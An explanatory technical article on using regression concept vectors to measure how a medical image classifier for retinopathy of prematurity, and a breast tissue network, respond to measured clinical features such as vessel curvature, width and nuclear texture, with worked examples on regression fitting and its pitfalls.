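# Measuring a medical image classifier's sensitivity to clinical features with regression concept vectors

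## What the analysis asks, and the background it needs

Regression concept vectors are a method for testing whether a trained image classifier's output responds to a feature that clinicians name and measure. For example, a network might grade images of premature infants' retinas as normal, pre-plus or plus, in order of increasing abnormality of the blood vessels. An ophthalmologist making the same judgement looks at how much the vessels bend and how wide they are. The network learned from expert-labelled images without being told to use these features, so it could grade well while relying on something that merely accompanies curved vessels. The analysis tests whether the network's score for plus rises as vessel curvature rises, and how its scores for the other two grades change at the same time.

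Graziani, Brown and colleagues studied this question for a retinopathy network in *Improved interpretability for computer-aided severity assessment of Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2019). Older grading programs explicitly computed curvature, width and tortuosity and graded from those numbers, so it was clear that they used these features. Deep networks matched experts' accuracy without being given a list of features, and it became an open question whether they had learned the same ones.

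### The disease and its grades

In retinopathy of prematurity (ROP), blood vessels grow abnormally in the retinas of infants born too early. In the worst cases the retina detaches and the child goes blind. *Deep Learning Interpretability*, a book chapter by members of the same research group, reports that ROP affects more than 14,000 infants a year in the United States, and that about one in ten of them need treatment. Doctors describe the disease using an international classification, now in its third edition. *Retinopathy of Prematurity and MicroRNAs*, a 2025 review, lists its main entries as the zone of the retina affected, the extent in clock hours, and a stage from 0 (immature vessels without disease) to 5 (complete detachment).

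Plus disease is graded separately from stage and concerns the vessels at the back of the eye. Sharafi, Amanollahi and colleagues (2025), in *Does field of view matter?*, describe it as prominent tortuosity and dilation of those vessels, a sign of severe ROP that calls for prompt treatment. In pre-plus disease, the vessels are abnormally tortuous, dilated or both, but not enough to count as plus. An eye therefore has both a stage and a vessel grade, and the network in the 2019 study outputs only the vessel grade.

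The boundaries between these grades are not sharp. The *International Classification of Retinopathy of Prematurity, Third Edition* (2021), written by a committee of 34 specialists, recognises a continuous spectrum of vessel abnormality from normal to plus. Sharafi and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which 22 experts graded 34 photographs. All 22 agreed on four photographs when choosing among three grades, and on seven when choosing between two. *SmartPlus*, a 2025 paper on scoring the disease continuously, attributes the disagreement mainly to experts drawing the lines between grades at different levels of abnormality.

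Human graders also seem to give more weight to vessel tortuosity than to dilation. *Key factors in a rigorous longitudinal image-based assessment of retinopathy of prematurity* (2021) compared graders' overall impressions with their scores for single signs, using kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Kappa was 0.42 to 0.57 for tortuosity, depending on the part of the retina in view, and only 0.12 to 0.21 for dilation. The network's training labels come from human graders, so if its output responds more strongly to one sign than to the other, it may have learned that weighting from them.

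### From an image to a class score

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the previous layer and produces new ones, called activations. A layer with 1,000 activations turns each image into a list of 1,000 numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. Images with similar activations lie close together in this space.

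The network produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all of them. If the logits are 2 for normal, 1 for pre-plus and 0 for plus, softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the plus logit rises to 1 and the other two stay the same, the probability of normal drops to 0.58. Because each probability depends on every logit, an analyst who wants to know what changes the score for one class usually works with that class's logit.

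To find out how a logit responds to a feature, the analyst needs a direction in activation space that stands for the feature, and then a derivative along that direction. Write **a** for an image's activations at the chosen layer, h for the logit of one class as a function of those activations, and **v** for a direction of length one. The directional derivative is

S = lim (ε → 0) [h(**a** + ε**v**) − h(**a**)] / ε = ∇h(**a**) · **v**

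where the gradient ∇h(**a**) lists how fast the logit changes with each activation separately. The dot means: multiply matching entries and add up the products.

As an example, suppose a layer has only two activations, which are (2, 1) for a given image, and let **v** be (0.8, 0.6), which has length one because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. If the gradient of the plus logit is (0.5, −0.25), its directional derivative along **v** is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.25. A small step of 0.1 along **v** moves the activations to (2.08, 1.06) and raises the plus logit by about 0.025. If the normal logit has the gradient (−0.3, 0.1), its derivative along **v** is −0.18, so the same step lowers it. If the pre-plus logit has the gradient (0.3, −0.4), its derivative along **v** is exactly zero because the effects of the two activations cancel. These derivatives hold only near this image, since the gradient in a deep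 network changes from point to point.

This number is the sensitivity of the class to the concept. Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020) note in *Concept attribution* that it is unrelated to sensitivity in the medical sense, which is the share of sick patients whom a test detects.

### Concepts that are present or absent

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017 preprint, 2018 conference paper) introduced the idea of taking this derivative along a human concept. In its method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), an analyst studying stripes collects pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures, runs both through the network and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the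 direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side. For each zebra picture, the analyst computes the sensitivity of the zebra logit along this vector. The TCAV score is the fraction of those pictures for which the sensitivity is positive.

The analysis doesn't change the network, and the concept doesn't have to be one of the network's training labels. The image sets can be small. In one of the paper's tests, 30 pictures per concept from an image search were enough.

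Kim and colleagues also tried the method on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a different eye disease, from 0 to 4. Their concepts were signs that doctors look for, including microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the retinal vessels. For the most severe grade, the scores were high for the relevant signs and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, however, the score was also high for a kind of aneurysm more typical of grade 2. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell it to give that sign less weight. It is encouraging that the unexpected score matched a known error, but this is only one case, judged by one expert.

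Microaneurysms can reasonably be labelled present or absent, because a retina either has some or has none. A 2023 presentation at iMIMIC, a workshop on interpretability in medical imaging, used six findings of this sort for diabetic retinopathy, including haemorrhages and fatty deposits (hard exudates).

Every retinal vessel curves to some degree, so no set of retinal images is "without curvature". A perfectly straight vessel would have a tortuosity index of 1. In the 2019 study, an eye that both the experts and the network graded as normal had a median index of 1.030, while an eye with plus disease that the network classified as pre-plus had a median of 1.082. An analyst could choose a threshold and label everything above it "curved", but that would discard the differences within each group. It would also add another arbitrary cut-point to a field where experts already disagree about the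 existing ones.

### Regression in place of classification

Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, proposed a fix that leaves most of the method intact. They dropped the two sets of examples and gave each image a number, the concept measure, such as the average area of the cell nuclei in a tissue sample or, in the later retinal work, the median curvature of the vessels. A linear regression then predicts that number from the activations:

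concept measure = **w** · **a** + error

The weights **w** point in the direction in which the predicted measure increases fastest. Dividing **w** by its length gives the regression concept vector. If the fit for curvature yields weights of (0.04, 0.03), their length is 0.05, and the vector is (0.8, 0.6), as in the example above. Moving one unit along this vector raises the predicted curvature by 0.05. The rest of the calculation is the one Kim and colleagues introduced, with the same gradient and dot product, but the direction now represents increasing curvature.

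A regression also gives R², the share of the variation in the measure that it predicts. Because a regression returns a vector even when fitted to noise, an analyst can use R² to check whether there was a relationship to fit before interpreting a sensitivity.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

The regression tests whether a clinical feature, such as vessel curvature, can be decoded from a layer's activations. A high R² on images not used in the fit means that a linear formula can recover curvature from those activations. Graziani and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, take the quality of the fit as a sign of how well the network has learned the concept. That interpretation needs some care, because a layer may carry information about curvature simply because it carries a great deal of information about the image, and later layers may not use it.

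The directional derivative measures whether the output responds to the fitted direction. This goes further than showing that a feature can be decoded from the activations, because the derivative also depends on the layers that lead to the class score. But the calculation shifts the activations, not the image, so the shifted point may not match any retina that a camera could photograph. The fitted direction may also capture other features that tend to increase with curvature, such as vessel width.

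**Would changing the feature in the image change the output?** Answering this requires redrawing the vessels with gentler bends, keeping everything else fixed, running the network again and comparing the outputs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of evidence causal validity and classes the gradients behind heatmaps as correlational. A concept sensitivity is also built from a gradient, so it seems fair to treat it with the same caution. The experiment is hard to control because a vessel drawn straighter must either become shorter or end somewhere else, so a second property always changes too.

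Kim and colleagues compared a sensitivity score, TCAV, with a test on altered inputs in a purpose-built setting. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Then they tested the networks on pictures without captions. Where accuracy held up, the network must have relied on the picture. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern. For cabs, both methods indicated that every network relied more on the picture than on the caption. So the second and third questions can have matching answers. However, captions are an easy case because they can be removed without changing the object pictured, which is impossible with a feature like the curvature of a vessel.

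### What a heatmap shows, and what it leaves out

The more familiar tool for explaining an image classifier is the saliency map, a heatmap that shows where in the image pixels affect a class score and how strongly. If a retinal network were responding to a watermark in the corner of the photograph, a heatmap might reveal it even if nobody had thought to look for one. Concept vectors can't reveal unanticipated features like this because they cover only the features that someone has listed and measured. They also don't show location, so a sensitivity to median curvature does not identify which vessel was responsible.

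When a heatmap highlights a vessel, it doesn't show whether the vessel's bend, width or position affected the score. Each map also describes only one image, so to draw a conclusion about a whole class, an analyst has to look through many maps and form an impression. A sensitivity is a number for a named feature, so an analyst can average or compare sensitivities across hundreds of images.

People may also read heatmaps less well than they think. Kim and colleagues showed 50 online workers saliency maps from two of their caption networks and asked how important the picture and the caption had been to the network's output. The workers identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The test covered only two types of map, so the result may not apply to others. In *Concept attribution*, Graziani and colleagues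 present concept scores as a complement to heatmaps, which seems sensible given what each leaves out.

### The procedure in order

1. Choose the clinical features and compute a concept measure for each one on every image in the concept set.
2. Run those images through the trained network and record the activations of one layer.
3. Fit a linear regression from the activations to the concept measure, check R² on images outside the fit, and scale the weights to length one.
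4. Check that the vector follows the named feature and not a correlated one.
5. For each image under study, compute the gradient of each class logit with respect to the layer's activations and take its dot product with the vector.
6. Summarise the sensitivities for each class, with the TCAV score or the bidirectional relevance score, and compare the classes.
7. Test the result against random vectors and repeated fits and, where possible, against images in which the feature itself has changed.

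## Turning clinical features into numbers

To compute a concept measure for a retinal image, software marks the vessel pixels, traces a line down the middle of each vessel, measures the vessel's bends and width, and reduces these measurements to one number.

The first step is to choose the features. In their 2020 paper, Graziani and colleagues take them from the questions doctors want answered and from published grading guidelines. If software can't measure a feature, the analyst can use labelled examples and a CAV instead. The paper also suggests testing features that shouldn't matter, such as colour changes in stained tissue, because a response to one would point to a fault in the network.

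### Finding and tracing the vessels

In *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2020), Yildiz, Tian and colleagues published i-ROP ASSIST, a free program that carries out the whole sequence for retinal images. Several of them also worked on the 2019 study.

The program starts with segmentation, or identifying which pixels show a vessel. A small neural network, trained on 200 images with hand-marked vessels, estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a vessel. The program then sets a cut-off based on the distribution of values in that image and keeps the pixels above it, producing a black-and-white vessel map. Next, it finds the centreline of each vessel and how the vessels connect, starting at the optic disc, where they enter the eye. A stretch of vessel between two branching or crossing points is called a segment.

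Some measures have a value at every point along a vessel, and others have one value per segment. The 2019 study used two of each:

| Measure | Formula | Clinical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature (per point) | κ(s): change in the vessel's direction per unit of length at point s | how sharply the vessel bends there |
| Average point diameter (per point) | Wn(x): vessel width at right angles to its course | absolute dilation |
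| Cumulative tortuosity index, CTI (per segment) | Lc / Lx: length along the curve divided by the straight-line distance (chord) between the ends | how much the vessel curls and twists |
| Average segment diameter (per segment) | number of vessel pixels / Lc | overall dilation |

A vessel with an arc length of 120 pixels and a chord of 100 pixels has a CTI of 120 / 100 = 1.2, so it is 20% longer than a straight vessel between the same ends. If its area is 480 pixels, its average segment diameter is 480 / 120 = 4 pixels. Curvature is zero on a straight stretch and equals one divided by the radius on a circular bend, so a bend with a radius of 50 pixels has a curvature of 0.02 per pixel.

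CTI is a ratio of two lengths, so it doesn't depend on image size, but the other three measures do. Doubling the resolution doubles every width in pixels and halves every curvature, so differences between images of different sizes will partly reflect camera settings unless the analyst corrects for size. i-ROP ASSIST resizes every image to 640 by 480 pixels, and Yildiz and colleagues list the resulting loss of quality as a limitation.

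### One value for the whole image

The regression needs a single value for each image, but an image contains many vessels. The median CTI describes a typical vessel even when one very twisted vessel raises the mean well above it. For example, if an eye has ten nearly straight vessels with CTIs of 1.01, 1.02 and so on up to 1.10, the mean and median are both 1.055. Adding one very twisted vessel with a CTI of 2.0 raises the mean to 1.141, which is higher than the CTI of any of the other ten vessels, but raises the median only to 1.06.

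In the 2019 study's two example eyes, the mean CTI was 0.015 above the median in the normal eye (mean 1.045) and 0.086 above it in the eye with plus disease (mean 1.168). A few badly twisted vessels in the diseased eye would produce the larger gap.

It isn't settled which summary suits the disease best. *SmartPlus* used the average of the highest 1% of curvature values in each image. This was the only one of its four features that separated normal from pre-plus eyes at the usual threshold (p = 0.003). Average tortuosity just missed the threshold, and maximum vessel width and vessel density were further off. If early disease shows up as a few sharp bends, a median will tend to miss it. But the paper made 40 such comparisons on 76 images, and a strict correction would require a p-value below 0.00125, so the result is only suggestive.

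### Tortuosity has no agreed formula

Researchers have proposed at least a dozen formulas for tortuosity, based on lengths, curvature or angles. They can disagree completely about the same vessel.

Two vessels can have the same CTI but different curvature. For example, two vessels might each span a chord of 100 pixels, one as a single semicircular arch with a radius of 50 pixels and the other as a wave of ten semicircles, each with a radius of 5 pixels, alternating above and below the chord. Both are 157 pixels long, so both have a CTI of 1.57, but the arch has a curvature of 0.02 per pixel and the wave 0.2.

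*SmartPlus* uses another formula, which squares the rate at which curvature changes along the vessel and averages the result over the vessel's length. The wave scores high, but the arch scores zero, the same as a straight vessel, because its curvature never changes. CTI ranks the same arch as extremely tortuous. *SmartPlus* describes its formula as more accurate than the length ratio because it accounts for the vessel's whole course. This claim has some merit, since the main vessels of a healthy retina follow broad arcs, which CTI counts as tortuosity.

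A result about "tortuosity" therefore applies only to the formula used to compute it. The 2019 study treats curvature and CTI as separate concepts, although an ophthalmologist might call either one tortuosity.

### From 143 measures to six

The 2019 study began with 143 measures, made up of 13 statistics for each of 11 types of feature. Eight of the statistics were ordinary, including the mean, the median and the extremes. The other five came from a Gaussian mixture model, which sorts an image's values into a normal and an abnormal cluster and describes each cluster by its average, spread and share of the total. Yildiz and colleagues, who also computed 143 measures, call such statistics "quite coarse" given the detail in a traced vessel map.

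To rank the measures, Graziani and colleagues trained 100 random forests on random splits of the data to separate normal eyes from those with pre-plus or worse. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each of which sorts images by whether a measure lies above some threshold. A measure's Gini importance reflects how much purer the groups become when the trees split on it. For example, a group of 50 normal and 50 diseased eyes has a Gini impurity of 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.5. If a threshold on CTI divides it into one group of 40 normal and 10 diseased eyes and another of 10 normal and 40 diseased eyes, the impurity of each is 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32. The drop of 0.18 counts toward CTI's Gini importance.

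The researchers noted the top five measures in each forest and kept those that appeared in at least 10% of the 100 rankings. Median CTI appeared in all 100, mean CTI in 87, median curvature in 85, mean curvature in 42, mean point diameter in 21 and average segment diameter in 10. (The main text lists the last of these as a mean and the appendix as a median, so anyone repeating the work should compute both.) These six filled 345 of the 500 top-five places. The other 155 went to at least 18 other measures, each of which appeared in fewer than ten rankings, so the lower end of the list is fairly arbitrary.

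This selection method favours measures of bending over measures of width. Of the 11 feature types that Yildiz and colleagues list, eight describe how vessels bend, two describe width and one describes distance from the optic disc. The method also favours features that distinguish normal eyes from the rest, which may not be the ones that best separate pre-plus from plus. Near-duplicate features are less likely to be selected, because a forest splits the credit between two measures that carry the same information.

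More importantly, measures rank higher if they predict the experts' labels. All six therefore differ between the grades regardless of what the network has learned, and a network trained on such labels will probably have activations that track these measures. They are well suited to testing whether the network uses the features clinicians use, but poorly suited to finding out whether it relies on something else.

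Vessel density, the share of the retina that vessels cover, is one feature the list leaves out. *Automated diagnosis of plus disease in retinopathy of prematurity* (2024) found a clear difference in density between images with and without plus disease, although some earlier studies had found no increase in eyes with ROP. *SmartPlus* suggests that density may influence expert graders without their intending it, and a network could have learned this from their labels. Graziani and colleagues note that the same analysis could use a different selection rule or all 143 measures.

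### How well the measures match expert grading

*Computer-Based Image Analysis for Plus Disease Diagnosis in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (Ataer-Cansizoglu, Bolon-Canedo and colleagues, 2015) tested the original i-ROP system on 77 images with hand-traced vessels. The system agreed with the reference diagnosis on 95% of images. That diagnosis combined three graders' readings with the clinical examination. Three experts scored between 92% and 96%, and 31 non-experts averaged 81%.

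That system also measured arteries and veins separately, as *Retinal Image Dataset of Infants and Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2024) notes in its review of earlier work. The later set of 143 measures doesn't separate them. This may make the measures less informative, because graders look mainly for tortuous arteries and dilated veins, according to *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease* (2026).

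With automatic segmentation, i-ROP ASSIST did very well on a small, well-studied set of 100 images and less well on a larger set of 5,512. Yildiz and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthier one. On the large set, the AUC was 0.94 for plus against the other grades and 0.88 for normal against the others. A deep network reached 0.98 and 0.94 on the same tasks. Replacing the program's final classifier with a simple linear one made little difference, so they concluded that the measures were limiting its performance. If they are right, the deep network uses information that the 143 numbers don't contain, and measuring its sensitivity to all of them would still leave part of the network's behaviour unexplained.

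*SmartPlus* predicted a severity score from 1 to 5 from four measures. Its average error was 0.38 of a grade, and its squared error was smaller than that of two of the four experts. Errors were measured against the experts' average score, which slightly favours the experts because it includes their own grades. However, an expert had removed the low-quality images beforehand.

The experts' disagreement over grades need not carry over to a continuous measure. Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016) asked six experts to grade images and also to say which of two images looked worse. Agreement on grades was poor, with an average weighted kappa of 0.27, but the experts' rankings from the paired comparisons correlated well with each other and also correlated with the i-ROP system's output. Experts seem to rank severity in much the same order, and a concept measure can preserve that order.

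### What segmentation error does to the later steps

Sometimes the software can't measure the vessels. *Using an Image Fusion Methodology to Improve Efficiency and Traceability* cites an earlier test of ROPtool, a semi-automated vessel-measuring program, on still frames from video examinations. The program could trace vessels in only 43% of the quadrants because the images were too poor. *The Novel Evidenced Assessment of Tortuosity system* also describes image quality as a frequent obstacle to automatic segmentation. Dropping the images that fail leaves a concept set of unusually clear photographs, and the vector fitted to them may not hold for ordinary ones.

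Smaller errors are harder to notice. If the segmentation adds a false side branch at the top of the semicircular arch described above, the program treats the arch as two quarter-circle segments. The CTI then falls from 1.57 to 1.11 for each half, even though the vessel hasn't changed. Width measurements are just as sensitive to small errors. In the 2019 study's two example eyes, the diameter measures were about 3.8 and 4.2 pixels in the normal eye and 5.2 and 5.9 in the eye with plus disease. A cut-off that thickened every vessel by one pixel would add an error equal to about two-thirds of that difference.

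If such errors are random, they add noise to the number the regression has to predict. When a quarter of the variation in a measure is noise, R² on new images can't exceed 0.75, even if the activations encode the true feature perfectly. An analyst might then wrongly conclude that the network learned the feature badly.

Systematic errors do more damage than random ones because they change the vector's direction. If blur hides the thinnest vessels in a photograph, the measured average width rises, and the "width" vector will partly point towards blurred images. Every sensitivity computed along that vector then mixes the network's response to width with its response to blur.

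The 2019 network's input was the segmented vessel map, not the photograph, so a vessel missing from the map is missing from both the concept measure and the network's input. Because both contain the same mistake, the regression can still fit well, and a high R² doesn't show that the measure matches the retina. Checking a sample of maps against hand-traced vessels would show how serious the problem is. *SmartPlus* tested its segmentation on 20 images, with a score of 91% for how well the vessel outlines matched the reference, and still corrected the maps by hand before measuring.

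### Nuclear area and texture in breast tissue

The same approach works for tissue samples, using cell nuclei instead of vessels. Pathologists who grade breast cancer look at how much the nuclei vary in size, shape and texture. In their 2018 study, Graziani and colleagues expressed these criteria as averages over each image patch. For size, they used nuclear area, the number of pixels inside a nucleus's outline. For shape, they used the eccentricity of a fitted ellipse and the Euler number, which is the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes.

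Texture is harder to define. The study used Haralick features, which depend on how often each pair of grey levels occurs in neighbouring pixels. Write p(i, j) for the share of neighbouring pairs with grey levels i and j. Two of the features are

angular second moment = Σ p(i, j)²

contrast = Σ (i − j)² p(i, j)

In a uniform nucleus, every pair is the same, so the angular second moment is 1 and the contrast is 0. In a checkerboard of grey levels 0 and 1, half the side-by-side pairs are (0, 1) and half are (1, 0), which gives an angular second moment of 0.5 and a contrast of 1. A third feature, correlation, measures how closely a pixel's grey level follows its neighbour's.

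The nuclei came from a public collection with hand-drawn outlines, which avoids most of the segmentation error that affects measurements of retinal vessels. Other errors remain because area in pixels depends on magnification, as vessel width does, and texture can change with how a laboratory stains its slides.

### Choosing the concept set

The 2020 paper suggests a concept set of about 30 images or more. That is very few for a regression on hundreds or thousands of activations, and the published studies used larger sets. The breast study had 300 patches. The 2020 paper's retinopathy set consisted of the normal and plus images from the classifier's training data, about 2,160 by the paper's counts.

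The number of different eyes was probably much smaller than the number of images. The training data included 1,080 images of plus disease from a database of 4,800, yet plus disease accounted for only about 3% of the similar collection that Yildiz and colleagues used. Graziani and colleagues balanced the grades by rotating and flipping images, which can turn one image into eight, so the 1,080 could come from as few as 135 originals. A rotated copy has the same curvature as its original, so it adds almost no new information about it.

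**Range of values.** The set should cover the values that the analyst wants to draw conclusions about. Normal eyes alone span a narrow range of tortuosity, which weakens the fit. The 2020 paper widened the range by combining normal and plus eyes, but left out pre-plus eyes to keep the set smaller than the training data. With only the two extremes, anything that differs between healthy and diseased eyes helps to predict curvature, so the vector can reflect disease in general rather than curvature alone. Including pre-plus eyes, and normal eyes with unusually curved vessels, would make it easier to separate curvature from disease.

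The concept set can overlap with the classifier's training images or be entirely separate. Reusing training images is convenient, but the network was already fitted to them and may separate their grades more cleanly than it would for new images. The breast study avoided this problem by using a separate collection with no tumour labels. However, images from a different source may differ in staining or quality, so a vector fitted on them may suit the classifier's own images less well. Held-out images from the same hospitals are a sensible compromise where there are enough of them.

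When the analyst splits the images into one set for fitting the regression and another for checking it, all images of one infant should go in the same set. Infants at risk of ROP are examined repeatedly, often in both eyes, and the vessels of an eye look much the same from one visit to the next. If images of the same eye appear in both sets, the regression can score well by relying on features that identify the eye instead of measuring the curvature of its vessels. Yildiz and colleagues kept each patient's images in a single set when they tested i-ROP ASSIST. Rotated and flipped copies of an image should also stay in the same set as the original.

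## Fitting the concept vector

Once every image in the concept set has a measure, the analyst can fit a regression that predicts the measure from one layer's activations. The main difficulty is that a layer usually has far more activations than the concept set has images.

### From feature maps to a list of numbers

The breast tissue and retinopathy networks are both convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces a map, called a channel, of how strongly its pattern appears at each position. A layer with h rows, w columns and p channels has h × w × p activations. The breast study used a ResNet, a standard design. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, its first layer (conv1) has 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 activations, and a layer near its output (res5a) has 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352.

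In their 2018 study, Graziani and colleagues flattened the maps into one long row containing all the activations. Their 2020 paper compares this with global pooling, which reduces each channel to a single number, its average or maximum over all positions. Pooling cuts conv1 to 64 numbers and res5a to 2,048.

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) applies the same regression to models that process both images and text. It uses only the activations at the last token (word fragment) of the prompt, so there are no maps to flatten or pool.

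### The least-squares fit

Write **a**ᵢ for the activations of image i, cᵢ for its concept measure and b for a constant. Least squares finds the weights **w** and the constant b that minimise

Σᵢ (cᵢ − b − **w** · **a**ᵢ)²

Subtracting the mean from each activation and from the measure makes b zero. Some analysts also divide by the standard deviation, as in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025), and must then convert the weights back before using them with a gradient in the original units. Suppose two activations have standard deviations of 1 and 3, and the fit on standardised values gives each a weight of 0.3. In the original units, the weights are 0.3 and 0.1, so the concept vector is (0.95, 0.32). Without the conversion, it would be (0.71, 0.71), which is a different direction.

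The score for unseen images is

R² = 1 − Σ (cᵢ − predicted cᵢ)² / Σ (cᵢ − mean c)²

For example, suppose three unseen eyes have tortuosity indices (CTIs) of 1.02, 1.06 and 1.10, and the regression predicts 1.03, 1.06 and 1.08. The squared errors add up to 0.0005 and the squared distances of the CTIs from their mean add up to 0.0032, so R² is 0.84. If the regression reversed the order and predicted 1.10, 1.06 and 1.02, R² would be −3. A negative value means predicting the mean for every eye would have given smaller squared errors in total.

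### Why a perfect fit on the training images means nothing

When there are more activations than images, many sets of weights fit the images exactly. For example, suppose two images have three activations each: (1, 0, 1) with a measure of 2, and (0, 1, 1) with a measure of 3. The weights (2, 3, 0) reproduce both measures, and so do (0, 1, 2). The two weight vectors are 68 degrees apart. For a new image with activations (1, 1, 0), the first predicts 5 and the second predicts 1.

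With 300 images and 100,352 activations, the regression can fit practically any 300 measures exactly, including random numbers, so R² on those images will be 1 whether or not the layer carries any information about the feature. Standard software picks the exact solution with the smallest weights, which is always a weighted sum of the training images' activations. The fitted vector therefore lies in a subspace of at most 300 dimensions, determined by whichever images the analyst collected.

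### What pooling gained and lost

In the breast tissue comparison, Graziani and colleagues fitted four nuclear measures with and without pooling. The table gives R² at the first layer and at res5a.

| Measure | conv1, flattened | conv1, maximum | conv1, average | res5a, flattened | res5a, maximum | res5a, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Contrast | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
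| Angular second moment | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Correlation | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

At res5a, both kinds of pooling improved every measure, and max pooling worked best. At conv1 and the next layer listed, res2a, average pooling brought all four measures down to zero. The paper concludes that pooling gives more robust vectors for all concepts, but its results support this only for the later layers. Average pooling probably fails at the early layers because their filters respond to simple edges and colours all over the patch. The measures describe only the nuclei, so averaging over the whole patch mixes the nuclei with everything around them.

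Pooling also improved the fit for retinal vessel measures. At Mixed3b, a fairly early layer of the Inception-v1 network that grades retinopathy, R² for average point diameter rose from 0.54 with flattened activations to 0.73 with average pooling. Average pooling worked better than max pooling for all six vessel measures, the reverse of the result at res5a. An analyst should therefore compare both on unseen images.

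Even after pooling, a layer can have more activations than there are images to fit. Pooled res5a has 2,048 activations for 300 breast patches, so the regression can fit the training patches perfectly, and only the score on unseen patches is informative. Mixed3b has 256 channels in the standard design, so pooling leaves 256 activations for the roughly 2,160 images in the retinal concept set, and an exact fit is normally impossible.

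### Ridge regression

Ridge regression deals with the surplus of activations by adding a penalty for large weights. It minimises

Σᵢ (cᵢ − b − **w** · **a**ᵢ)² + λ‖**w**‖²

where ‖**w**‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at zero, this is ordinary least squares. As λ grows, the weights shrink, but they don't all shrink equally. Ridge shrinks them most along directions in which the activations hardly vary between images, because noise can easily produce a large weight there.

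Suppose the centred activations have a sum of squares of 100 along one direction and 1 along another at right angles to it. Ridge multiplies the least-squares weight along each direction by s/(s + λ), where s is the sum of squares along that direction. With λ = 10, the factors are 100/110 = 0.91 and 1/11 = 0.09. Least-squares weights of (0.6, 0.8) become (0.55, 0.07), and scaling to length one gives (0.99, 0.13). The scaling cancels the overall shrinkage, but the vector has still turned by about 46 degrees, so the choice of λ can change every sensitivity the analyst computes later.

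Pooling improved the fit more than ridge did. For average point diameter at Mixed3b, ridge raised R² from 0.54 to 0.63 without pooling, and ridge with average pooling reached 0.81. The paper lists R² for pooling without ridge as 0.73 in one table and 0.80 in another. For average segment diameter, ridge with pooling gave 0.75, and pooling alone is listed as both 0.65 and 0.74. Ridge may therefore have added nearly 0.1 to the pooled fit or only 0.01. In breast tissue, ridge with pooling reached 0.71 for angular second moment at res5a, compared with 0.70 for maximum pooling alone.

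λ has no standard value because its effect depends on the scale and number of the activations. Graziani and colleagues searched from 0 to 1 million and chose 10,000 for flattened retinal activations and 1 for pooled ones. If the analyst picks λ by the regression's score on the test images, that score is no longer a fair test of the fit.

Nested cross-validation avoids this problem. The analyst sets aside one part of the data, chooses λ by splitting the remainder again, and only then scores the fit on the part set aside. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a paper on language models, used this approach to predict a rate for each of 500 concepts from 5,376 numbers. It tried 25 values of λ in three inner splits within each of five outer splits. The selected λ was about 15 million in every outer split, and R² on the held-out parts was 0.44. The final vector came from a fit to all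 500 concepts and was scaled to length one. For retinal images, each infant's images would have to stay together in both the inner and outer splits.

Lasso regression penalises the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, which sets many of them to exactly zero. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* used lasso, averaged the weights from five fits on different parts of the data, and then scored the averaged weights on validation images.

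### Adjusted R²

Adding activations to a regression can only raise R² on the images used for the fit, even if the new activations are noise. Adjusted R² corrects for this:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

where n is the number of images and p the number of activations. For nuclear area at conv1 with maximum pooling, R² was 0.34, with 300 patches and 64 activations. The adjusted value is 1 − 0.66 × 299/235 = 0.16.

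The formula fails once the number of activations reaches the number of images minus one, because the denominator is then zero or negative. At res5a with pooling, it would turn an R² of 0.70 into 1 − 0.30 × 299/(−1,749) = 1.05, which would mean that the regression explained more than all of the variation. For breast tissue, Graziani and colleagues therefore gave adjusted values only at conv1.

The correction is also meant for scores on the images used for the fit. The 2020 paper describes its R² as measured on unseen data, where unnecessary activations already lower the score, so adjusting it penalises them twice. The zeros at conv1 suggest that the images were unseen, because on the fitting images 64 activations of pure noise would be expected to reach an R² of about 64/299 = 0.21.

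The paper's adjusted R² values for retinal vessels look unreliable. One is higher than the R² it adjusts (0.71 against 0.70), which can't happen when there are enough images for the formula to apply. Mixed5c has 1,024 channels in the standard design, so with about 2,160 images, an R² of 0.76 would adjust to 0.54, but the paper lists 0.76 for both. Using plain R² on unseen images avoids these problems.

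### Where in the image the feature lies

Pooling keeps how strongly each pattern appears but discards its position. This suits a measure such as median curvature, which also ignores position. But a pooled vector can't distinguish bends near the optic disc from bends further out, which may matter for plus disease because it concerns the vessels at the back of the eye. If so, the analyst could average each channel over that region alone.

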